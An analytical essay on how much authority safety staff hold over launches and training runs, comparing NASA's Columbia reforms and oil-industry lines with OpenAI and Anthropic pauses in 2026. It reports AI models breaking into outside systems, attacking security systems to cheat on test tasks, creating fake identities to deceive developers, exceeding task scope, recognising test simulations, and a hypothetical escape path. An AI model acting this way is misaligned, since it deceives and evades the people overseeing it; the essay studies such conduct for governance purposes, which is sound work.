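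The investigators said that safety staff had to choose between "rubber-stamping" engineers' work and arguing in meetings where the other side almost always knew more. An independent salary would have made it less risky to argue, but safety staff would also have needed the means to run their own tests to gather evidence. The investigators later tested the wing's panels themselves, and wrote that NASA's safety experts would have had the authority to do so if the agency had had a strong safety culture.

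Some evidence from Columbia supports closer contact rather than more independence. The Debris Assessment Team had the right experts but little direct connection to the Mission Management Team. The investigators called this the most compelling reason communication about the debris was so poor. One group of managers got a 40-minute presentation of the engineers' findings, but the Mission Management Team got a three-minute version. The engineers had applied a computer model to a piece of foam 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for. An engineer who regularly worked with Ham might have had a better chance of explaining why that mattered.

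### Taking safety requirements away from the programme

The investigators recommended an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical requirements. Only this authority would be able to grant a waiver, which is permission to fly without meeting a requirement. At the time, NASA listed 4,222 parts whose failure would destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers. NASA had left more than a third of those waivers unreviewed for ten years.

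The new authority would also decide which events counted as anomalies and check independently that a shuttle was ready for launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. A separate recommendation would give the headquarters safety office its own budget and line authority over the shuttle's safety staff. Warwick (2003) quoted Stephen Turcotte, one of the investigators, as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

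This could have changed how NASA handled the request for photographs. If the authority had classified the foam strike as a serious anomaly on the second day, the engineers would not have had to convince Ham that it was one. In an AI company, a similar authority would decide which tests a model must pass and whether a team may skip one. The head of product would still choose the features, the price and the launch date, but she couldn't relax a test to meet that date.

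The authority would exist alongside a right for safety staff to stop work. In 2002, a task force had proposed giving an independent safety group one of three "keys" needed to approve a launch, so that it could block any flight. The investigators did not consider this a perfect solution, but they agreed that independent safety staff should be able to halt preparations or step in after launch. It is easier for a safety group to withhold its key if it has already set the requirement that the shuttle fails to meet.

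The investigators based their recommendations partly on organisations with good safety records. The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme had run reactors for a total of more than 5,500 years without a reactor accident. The Aerospace Corporation, which checks rockets for the US Air Force and has no stake in their cost or schedule, was associated with a launch failure rate of 2.9 percent, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches. These figures are encouraging but don't isolate the effect of independence, since the Air Force and commercial companies may also differ in their rockets, budgets and payloads.

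### What NASA did next

In its plan for returning to flight, NASA (2004) accepted the findings and promised to comply with the recommendations. According to BTW Media, NASA changed how the Mission Management Team worked, created independent engineering capacity and flew again in July 2005. An independent group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations due before that flight. During the flight, the tank shed another large piece of foam from a different area, and NASA paused again for a redesign.

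A report published by SpaceRef criticised NASA for endorsing the recommendations before working out what they implied. It argued that NASA should have weighed them against the other risks it already knew about and spent its limited money where it would reduce risk most. Changing reporting lines involves the same trade-off, because an independent authority needs experienced engineers, some of whom would otherwise be fixing the hardware.

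NASA flew 22 more shuttle missions after Columbia without losing a crew, which is weak evidence that the reforms worked. Columbia's last flight was the 113th shuttle mission and the second to end in disaster. If the risk had stayed at 2 in 113 per flight, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been about 68 percent. NASA also redesigned the tank during this period, so even a much longer safe record could not show how much of the improvement came from the new authority.

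### Hopkins's case for central lines

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins reached a similar conclusion from accidents in the oil and gas industry. He argues that technical specialists should report to more senior specialists in a central reporting line, independent of the managers who run a site or business. According to a profile in Safety Solutions, Hopkins was an expert witness at the inquiry into a 1998 gas plant explosion near Melbourne. He also advised US investigators on the 2005 disaster at BP's Texas City refinery and the company's 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico.

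Suppose an engineer at a refinery thinks that a unit should shut down for repairs. If the engineer reports to the site manager, they have to persuade the person whose site will lose production and who will later assess their work. If they report to a chief engineer at headquarters, they can take the problem to someone responsible for good engineering, who can then raise it with the site manager's superiors. The refinery engineer would just be talking to their own boss, whereas Rocha felt that he would be going over his managers' heads.

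At a refinery, engineers can report to a technical department that isn't responsible for production. It is less obvious how to apply this to an AI company, where the most senior technical department is often research, which trains the models. A safety lead who reports to the head of research has some independence from a product team that wants to launch. But for a decision to stop a training run, the head of research is in the same position as the refinery's site manager. To be independent for both decisions, the safety lead would have to report to someone outside both research and product.

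Hopkins's recommendations, like some of the Columbia investigators' conclusions, draw on research into organisations that run dangerous technology with very few accidents. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue that this research oversimplifies the problems of building complex systems, and that following some of its recommendations could cause accidents. An arrangement that works for a navy running reactors may therefore not work for a company whose models change every few months.

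An inquiry may find that specialists at a refinery that exploded reported to the site manager. To know whether this made an explosion more likely, investigators would also need to know how common this structure was among refineries that had not exploded. If 80 percent of the refineries that had explosions used this structure, but so did 80 percent of all refineries, the structure would not predict explosions.

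### OpenAI moves its safety staff

OpenAI has changed its reporting lines several times since 2024. It created a Preparedness team in 2023 to track catastrophic risks from its models. The team's first two heads had moved to other work by April 2025. That month, a spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI had consolidated all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, which can recommend safeguards but not impose them. Sandhini Agarwal chaired the group, whose chairs serve one-year terms. OpenAI had also distributed the preparedness work among several teams, including the capabilities, evaluations and safety mitigations teams.

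This arrangement separated the people who ran the tests from the group that judged the results. One possible advantage is that a single group could track what the company had promised. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures had been so "siloed" that they could never tell what OpenAI had promised, whether it had kept those promises or who was working on them. But a central group only knows what the separate teams report to it, so it could have the same problem.

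In February 2026, OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team, whose former head, Joshua Achiam, became the company's chief futurist. A larger change followed in July. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) cites a Wired report on a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis, reporting to Glaese.

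Chen's reason in the memo was that OpenAI was training models much more often and releasing them faster, which meant "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He also told Wired that safety work should be integrated with the development of frontier models and have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

Critics focused on the new reporting line. Stan (2026) noted in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader for the second time in less than two years. The newsletter article *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety* (2026) argued that the structure mattered more than the number of safety leaders who had left. Glaese reports to Chen, so the executive in charge of research now also oversees the safety teams.

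Chen has a point about speed. If safety staff need three weeks to understand each new model, they spend about a ninth of a six-month release cycle catching up, and about a third of a two-month cycle. Staff who work with the researchers from the beginning can avoid much of this delay. The interviews with ethics staff also support early involvement.

But faster releases also give safety staff and researchers more occasions to disagree about delays. A safety engineer who wants to stop a training run for a month reports to managers who are also responsible for research. Glaese's background in alignment may make her more willing than another research leader to accept the delay. Even so, the engineer depends on her views and Chen's, and their successors may have different ones.

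The merger also affects the 30-minute rule that OpenAI adopted the following month for alarms during training. The safety and research teams both help judge whether an alarm is false, and both now report to managers under Chen. An engineer who disagrees with the research team about an alarm can still ask for a pause, but the first executive above both of them also wants the training run to succeed.

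### The dispute over the Preparedness team

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, saying the team still existed, with research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement who all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Constantin admitted she should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

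The Financial Times had also reported that senior staff in existing teams were now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity, so the two sides agree on that but disagree about whether these people still form a Preparedness team. The company's Head of Preparedness, hired earlier in the year, was still on its roster in July, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.

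Constantin's original article objected that no single team now had an overview of the risks. This matters when a danger spans more than one team's subject. Suppose the cybersecurity staff find that a model can break into some networks, while the staff working on self-improvement find that it can run long research projects unsupervised. Neither result crosses a threshold, but a model that can do both might be able to escape the company's control and keep working elsewhere. Someone has to consider the two results together to notice this risk. The Columbia investigators found the same weakness at NASA, where nobody in the shuttle programme was responsible for assessing the overall risk from its separate systems.

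If OpenAI's account is right, Jain is the obvious person to do this, and the Safety Advisory Group can do it again when it reviews the results. The team's name would then matter little, though it would matter more if the specialists took their priorities from different department heads and sent Jain only a summary.

Safety staff continued to leave that summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed Heidecke, Achiam, Agarwal and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been there for less than a year. These departures add to the turnover that makes informal authority harder to keep, but they don't show that the merger was a mistake, because people leave companies for many reasons.

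It will be difficult to tell whether the July merger made OpenAI safer. The company's agents broke into Hugging Face that same month, too soon for the new structure to have had much effect. By November, OpenAI had also added new monitoring, outside assessors and a system for stopping research jobs. If it has fewer serious incidents in 2027, Chen could credit the merger, while his critics could credit the monitoring. If it has more, Chen could say that the models became more dangerous. Counting incidents would therefore be less informative than comparing how quickly safety staff learned of problems, and how often managers accepted their requests for a delay, before and after July.

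### Combining early access with independent pay

A company can embed safety staff in a team without letting that team's manager decide their pay. The table compares this hybrid with other arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who decides pay and promotion | When safety staff learn of a plan | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded staff | Head of the team they assess | While the team is still discussing it | They may lose out if they object |
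| Independent reporting line | Head of safety | When the rules require the team to tell them | They may be late and know too little |
| Embedded staff with independent pay | Head of safety | While the team is still discussing it | They may come to share the team's assumptions |
| Independent technical authority | Managers outside the programme | When the team needs approval or a waiver | The authority needs scarce experts of its own |
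| Outside verifier | The verifier's own managers | When the contract gives them access | The company can limit what they see |

In the third arrangement, a safety engineer might spend four days a week with the team that trains a model and one day with other safety staff. The head of safety would review the engineer's performance and decide on promotion. The team's manager could comment on whether the engineer was useful, but couldn't lower the engineer's pay for asking for a delay.

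The money for the post also has to come from outside the training team. The safety offices at NASA's centres employed many of the staff who checked the shuttle, but the shuttle programme paid for much of their work. On an organisation chart this resembled the hybrid, but safety staff still depended on the programme they were checking. An AI company could repeat the mistake if the head of safety set an engineer's salary but the research department could cancel the post in next year's budget.

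Independent pay doesn't stop embedded staff from becoming too close to their colleagues. The Columbia investigators worried about this at the Kennedy Space Center, where quality inspectors belonged to the department that prepared the shuttles. An engineer who has spent six months helping to plan a training run may find it hard to see its flaws. Someone who hopes to join the research team later also has a reason to please it, whoever pays them now.

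Rotation can help. The Navy's reactor programme regularly moves key headquarters staff into field positions and back, so they know the work without staying in one place. However, each new person has to build trust with the team again. A company with two safety engineers on a team could move one each year, so that someone on the team always knows both the model and the people.

Heads of safety should probably serve longer terms. The director of the Navy's reactor programme serves for at least eight years, compared with one year for members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. A long term makes it easier to build informal authority. It also lets the head of safety remember why the company adopted a requirement, which is useful when someone asks for an exception.

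Small companies may not be able to afford a full version of any of these designs. A company with five safety specialists could embed three with the teams that train models and build products, and keep two to review training runs and launches. All five would report to a head of safety outside research and product. The embedded specialists could warn the reviewers about problems months before a launch, and the reviewers would not have to approve a plan they had helped to write.

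## Case reports: what happened when a launch or training run was at stake

Most public accounts of safety staff's role in a disputed launch or training run concern OpenAI. In three cases from 2022 to 2024, former or anonymous employees said OpenAI or its partner Microsoft had cut safety work short. In 2026, OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic each announced pauses.

### A GPT-4 test in India

In 2022 Microsoft began testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Some OpenAI employees believed that it contained GPT-4, which was still unreleased. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, later said he had been told that Microsoft did this without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, which it ran jointly with OpenAI. He added that the board learned of the test from reports of Bing behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release. Kevin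 Roose (2024) reported these claims in the New York Times article *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance*.

Microsoft at first denied that the tests in India had used any OpenAI model. It later told the newspaper that some of them had mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand. Microsoft's later statement confirms that the tests lacked approval, but not that the board failed to act afterwards. Keach Hagey reports in *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Sam Altman, that OpenAI's independent directors also found out by chance. An employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour meeting of OpenAI's board at which executives had not mentioned the test.

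None of these accounts describes a safety lead who asked for a hold and didn't get one. The safety board had the right to approve the release, but it could use that right only if someone told it what Microsoft was about to do. A technical lock, such as the Control Room system that OpenAI now uses for research jobs, might have helped.

According to mtslive, in *OpenAI Paces the Frontier*, OpenAI delayed the public release of GPT-4 by seven months for alignment testing, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In 2019 the company had also withheld the full version of GPT-2, an earlier language model, for fear of misuse.

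### The promised fifth of OpenAI's compute

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves. Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever led it. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years.

By May 2024 there was news that OpenAI had not provided the promised compute (Fortune, 2024). Tech Brew cites a later New Yorker report that the team got only about 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

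That figure may not be directly comparable with the 20 percent. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023 and used 400 units over the following year. The promise would then come to 20 units, or 5 units a year if spread evenly over four years, which is 1.25 percent of what the company used that year. On the reading most generous to OpenAI, it could therefore have owed roughly 1 to 2 percent at that stage. But a reader of the announcement would probably have expected much more, and the promise named no yearly amount that Leike could have demanded.

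Leike resigned in May 2024. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities for quite some time, and that it had neglected safety in favour of "shiny products" (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). Altman publicly agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI dissolved Leike's team and moved its remaining members into other research. Less than ten days later, the company announced the Safety and Security Committee, with Altman as its first leader.

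Leike wanted compute rather than a delay, but a safety team that can't run its experiments also has a weaker case for a delay.

### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in the same week that Leike resigned. Two months later, Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski (2024) of the Washington Post described the preparations in *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it ‘failed’ its first test*. Their sources said that the company had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet its May launch date, and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release.

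OpenAI told the newspaper it had not cut corners on safety, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the team that ran the tests said a week had been enough time to complete them, but that doing them that way was not best and the company was rethinking its approach.

The two sides therefore agree that time was short but disagree about whether this made the tests worse. GPT-4o passed, as the employees had expected. The case is stronger evidence that the launch date determined how long testers had than that executives released a model they knew was dangerous. It also doesn't show what would have happened if the model had failed on the last day, when the party was already planned.

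### OpenAI's pauses in August 2026

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company stopped jobs in its research clusters that let frontier models execute code or reach the internet through tools. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, and reviewed each job to decide whether it could resume.

Three longer stoppages followed, which thezvi usefully separates:

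- OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including Astra.
- From 7 August, it held back any work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, as Infosecurity Magazine reported.
- It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, meant for a later model, until 28 August.

OpenAI wrote that the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no dollar figure. Forkast quotes Mia Glaese, head of safety since the July merger, as saying OpenAI was "very far from everything running back to normal". OpenAI was also preparing to go public, and Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, thought the pause would probably have caused a strong market reaction if the company had already been listed. A pause also gives competitors time to catch up, as the PYMNTS headline *OpenAI Slams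 the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* suggests.

Altman tried to limit these worries by saying that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. A pause like this is easier for an executive to accept because customers don't notice when an unannounced model is delayed.

Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, publicly explained the pauses. Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they did things their developers did not intend. Neither man said who had first proposed the pauses or whether safety staff had wanted longer ones.

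### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August because the model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said the slowdown may be the first public example of a leading developer delaying a model over such concerns. OpenAI voluntarily told the US government about the delay, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

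On 1 September OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was at the Critical level. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also judged its safeguards good enough for release. It launched the model a few days later, at first reserving the most advanced cybersecurity abilities for a small group of testers.

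OpenAI supported this judgement by comparing Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests where users tried to get around the rules on cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and Sol refused 59 percent. In a simulation based on the July incident, OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks that they could cheat on by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried this in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none.

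The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, got a less reassuring result later that month. It found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model created fake identities to deceive software developers and posted comments from fake accounts disputing accurate security reviews.

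The institute noted that Astra often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, which makes both sets of results harder to interpret. A model that recognises a test might attack because it thinks nothing real is at stake, or behave well because it expects to be watched. The second possibility makes OpenAI's finding of no attempts weaker evidence than it appears.

OpenAI delayed parts of its Astra model's development and added safeguards, so a safety lead there could see the release as a success, or as a defeat if they had asked for more time or for outside test results before the launch. OpenAI has not published what its Safety Advisory Group recommended.

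### A second halt in September

After a model in training reached the internet on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October, with the models cut off from the internet.

The September incident seems to have done much less damage than the break-in at Hugging Face, yet the halt covered evaluations as well as training. One possible reason is that OpenAI had just spent weeks strengthening its network controls, and an executive has more to lose when a problem happens again after assuring the public that it is under control.

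### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic took a different public position in August, saying it would not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Yet on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the sets of tasks on which a model trains) for several weeks.

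The two statements don't necessarily conflict, because Anthropic could pause certain training tasks while other work on the same models continued. It had reason to look at those tasks because its models had also got into outside organisations' systems during tests. Fortune (2026) reports that both companies named their reinforcement learning environments as a source of the problem. Anthropic said its Mythos 5 model kept believing it was in a simulation even after seeing evidence that it was connected to the live internet.

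Six months earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn its general pledge to pause when its safeguards were inadequate. It paused some work anyway, so a company may slow down even without a strict written rule. The episode doesn't show whether Anthropic would accept a much longer pause without one.

### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to Astra, in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained that the model fell short in staying within the scope of its task and in how it reported its work to users. Jackson puts it more bluntly, saying the model was more likely than previous models to deceive and to go beyond what a task allowed.

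Jain, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, also described a trade-off. A model that keeps strictly to its instructions may give up when it meets an obstacle, which Jain called laziness. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Some customers would presumably have considered this an improvement, so the safety problem was tied to something the product team wanted.

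The announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where a company would normally want to show its best new model. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic. But OpenAI had other products to offer. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that OpenAI had added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before, and that it said more models would follow soon. OpenAI also planned to keep building on GPT-6.1 Astra's base model, so it did not lose its whole investment.

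Jackson expected some people to claim that OpenAI was making its model sound dangerous only to attract attention. He pointed out that investors were reacting badly to news about safety problems, so this kind of publicity was expensive. He gave OpenAI credit for the decision but objected to a private company making it.

### The cases side by side

| Case | What safety staff asked for | Who decided | Pressure | Outcome | How good the source is |
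|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | No known request; the joint board had not reviewed the test | Microsoft | Preparing a new version of Bing | The test went ahead | Second-hand claim by a former employee; Microsoft later confirmed the missing review |
| Superalignment, 2023–24 | The promised compute | OpenAI's leadership | Other teams also needed compute | Reported shortfall; Leike resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team | Public promise and named critic; press reports for the amount |
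| GPT-4o, 2024 | More time for tests | OpenAI's leadership | Fixed launch date | Launch on schedule | Anonymous employees; OpenAI denied cutting corners |
| OpenAI's training pauses, August 2026 | Not public | OpenAI's leadership | Competitors, planned share sale | Two-week pause; largest run on hold until 28 August | Detailed company statements, with no independent check of the pauses |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Not public | OpenAI's leadership | Demand for a new flagship model | Release after a partial delay, with limits on use | Company statements; separate government tests of the model |
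| OpenAI's second halt, September 2026 | Not public | OpenAI, with no person named | Competitors, planned share sale | 11 days without training or evaluating the strongest models | News reports of company statements |
| Anthropic's pause, summer 2026 | Not public | Anthropic, with no person named | Competitors, planned share sale | Some training environments paused for several weeks | Company statement and press report |
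| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Not public | OpenAI, with no person named | Conference the next day, customers threatening to leave | No release; work on the base model continues | Named official gave reasons; OpenAI did not give test scores |

Employees were the ones who talked about the older cases, so there is better evidence of what they wanted. For the 2026 cases, the evidence is better on what the companies did, but there is almost nothing on what safety staff had asked for.

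### Why work stopped in 2026

The most obvious difference is a visible incident. Three of the five cases from 2026 began with models that had reached outside systems, and the other two came within weeks of such an episode. Executives therefore had real examples of how a model might escape. Daudigeos's construction study similarly found that safety advisers gained influence where the accident record was poor.

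But an incident alone may not be enough. If Kokotajlo's account is right, the joint safety board received reports of Bing's strange behaviour and still let the release continue. Those reports were about a chatbot being odd or unpleasant to its users, whereas the 2026 incidents involved another company's computers and possible legal liability.

Measurable thresholds also helped, at least with Astra. The framework defined Critical capability before the model existed, so staff could compare the test results with that definition and didn't have to convince anyone in August that such a capability would be dangerous. The Superalignment team also had a number, 20 percent, but it helped them little. One reason may be that a model's test score arrives shortly before a decision and someone has to respond to it, whereas a team can be short of compute for months without executives having to act on any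 particular day.

Executive support was much more explicit in 2026. Altman said that it was a good time to slow down, and Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) quotes him as expecting progress on alignment and safety to set OpenAI's pace from then on. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also shifted resources towards safety, which is close to what Leike had wanted two years earlier. This support may have been a result of the July incident rather than a separate cause. Either way, a safety lead can quote the chief executive to a reluctant research manager.

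Outsiders were watching more closely too. Hugging Face knew about the break-in, so OpenAI could not have kept it secret, and the government knew about the delay to Astra. In the GPT-4o case, the public learned about the rushed tests two months after the launch, too late for the news to affect the date.

The cost of a delay explains less than one might expect about whether a company delays. OpenAI kept to its launch date for GPT-4o, even though another week or two of testing would probably have cost it less than the pauses of 2026. Cost may matter more when combined with an executive's view of the danger.

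GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra are easier to compare because OpenAI decided on both in the same month, under much the same scrutiny. OpenAI attributes the different outcomes to the test results. It says GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope, while GPT-6.1 Astra did not meet the required standard. This suggests that the people who design and run alignment tests can affect a release even without a veto.

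There is also a commercial explanation. OpenAI needed Astra as its new flagship, but by late September it had Astra, Sol and Luna to sell and could do without GPT-6.1. Both explanations fit the public facts. A stronger test would be a case where a model fails its alignment tests and the company has no recent product to sell in its place.

### Expensive pauses that held

The economic model of lent authority predicts that costly holds fail. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were costly, but the company kept to them for days or weeks, which seems at first to count against the prediction.

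But the cost in that model is net of the harm that the executive expects the hold to prevent. Suppose a pause costs $60 million. Before an incident, the executive sees a 2 percent chance that continuing will lead to a $500 million loss, so she expects the pause to prevent $10 million of harm. Its net cost is $50 million, and she may well overrule a safety lead who asks for it. After an incident, she puts the chance at 20 percent. The pause now prevents $100 million of expected harm, $40 million more than it costs, so she has a reason to order it even if no safety lead has asked.

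If OpenAI's executives thought this way, the August and September pauses did not depend on lent authority. The prediction applies when an executive doubts the danger but respects the hold anyway, and no public account shows that this happened in 2026.

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra may be a better test of whether lent authority survives a costly hold. The model had not caused a public incident, and it was better than earlier models at pursuing difficult tasks, so some executives could have argued for releasing it with extra monitoring. If they did and then gave way to Jain's team, lent authority survived. If they agreed with the safety staff from the start, the decision shows only that the tests persuaded them.

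The older cases do not clearly confirm the model either. The employees who wanted more time for GPT-4o lost, as the model would predict, but they were not asking executives to honour an earlier promise. Leike's case fits better. OpenAI publicly promised his team computers when it would not have to give up most of them until later, and reportedly fell short once other teams wanted them.

The cases show that AI companies sometimes accept an expensive delay for safety, but not whether a safety lead can get one before anything has gone wrong.

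### Would executives have paused anyway?

Joshua Saxe argued that OpenAI paused training out of self-interest, because models that break out of their containers and sabotage their own usefulness are a poor product and expose the company to legal claims. In his view, any competent executive would have stopped the training, and safety staff at most carried out the order. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quoted Saxe on his blog, thezvi, agreed that OpenAI had little choice. But he thought the company had previously taken less care than even its own interests called for, so incentives alone had not worked very well.

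A shortage of computing power may have made it easier to slow down later. In September Altman told employees that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its competitors. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that, around the same time, the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much compute. Less training could free some computers for paying customers. But this can't explain the August pauses, because Astra was not yet on sale.

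Employees also seem to have mattered. In July, before OpenAI announced its pauses, staff at several companies publicly asked for slower development, according to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*. When OpenAI explained the pauses, Jason Wolfe, an employee, thanked Pachocki for being vocal about safety. Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left without a pause. An executive who fears losing researchers has a reason to listen to them even when she thinks they are wrong, so this kind of influence does not depend on a safety lead persuading her.

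OpenAI had faced this kind of pressure before. When its board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless he returned, and the board gave way, as *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* recounts. The employees had no formal say over who ran the company, but they used their influence to restore a chief executive whom several safety-minded directors had wanted to remove. Staff pressure therefore does not always favour the people worried about safety.

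Safety staff may have influenced the details of the August pauses more than the decision to pause. After such a public failure, executives would probably have stopped some work anyway. But someone still had to decide how strict the new environments should be and which jobs could restart. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the secure environments first, which suggests that people who cared about that work had a say. Setting the conditions for restarting the largest run was arguably as important as ordering the hold.

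To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need dated records of who first proposed each pause, how dangerous executives thought the situation was at the time, and how long safety staff wanted the pause to last. If the staff asked for six weeks and got two, they influenced the decision without controlling it. If executives proposed two weeks before hearing from the staff, even complete agreement between them would not show that the staff influenced the decision.

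### Which disputes reach the press

Reporters usually learn about a dispute because someone leaves, and people who leave are not a random sample. Suppose safety staff at each of two companies ask for 40 holds in a year. Executives accept 26 at the first company and five at the second, and at each company two of the rejections lead to resignations that make the news. Newspaper readers learn of two defeats at each company, although safety staff succeeded 65 percent of the time at the first and 12.5 percent at the second.

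Holds that executives accept rarely become news, since the result may just be a product that launches a week late without trouble. According to thezvi, Anthropic's risk report mentions that the company had to return to an earlier point in training its Mythos model after an alignment mistake. This was presumably expensive, but it attracted far less attention than OpenAI's pauses. Rejected requests for a hold are even harder to find when nobody resigns over them, because both the executive and the safety lead have reasons to keep quiet.

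People who leave also give different accounts. Kokotajlo said that he resigned after losing confidence in OpenAI. Fortune (2024) reported that Sutskever, who had led the same team as Leike and left in the same month, wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AI that was "both safe and beneficial". He may have been sincere or just polite. Someone who read only Leike's account would have a very different impression of how OpenAI treated the team from someone who read only Sutskever's.

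Former employees may also have new interests. Fortune (2025) lists several prominent critics of OpenAI who once held senior posts there, including Leike and Dario Amodei. Both went on to work at Anthropic, a competitor that Amodei co-founded. Their experience makes them well placed to judge OpenAI, and their criticism may be right, but that criticism also helps their new employer look more careful. Other employees may stay silent to protect their job prospects or because they fear the company. Fortune's May 2024 article mentioned leaks about OpenAI's aggressive tactics towards former employees.

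Employees' departures made OpenAI look worse than an average week inside the company would. The cases from 2026 probably have the opposite bias, because the companies chose what to announce. OpenAI gains some credit for announcing that it held back a model, but it has little reason to announce that an executive turned down a request for a delay. If safety staff had asked in August for a pause of two months rather than two weeks and been refused, the company's post could have been worded the same way.
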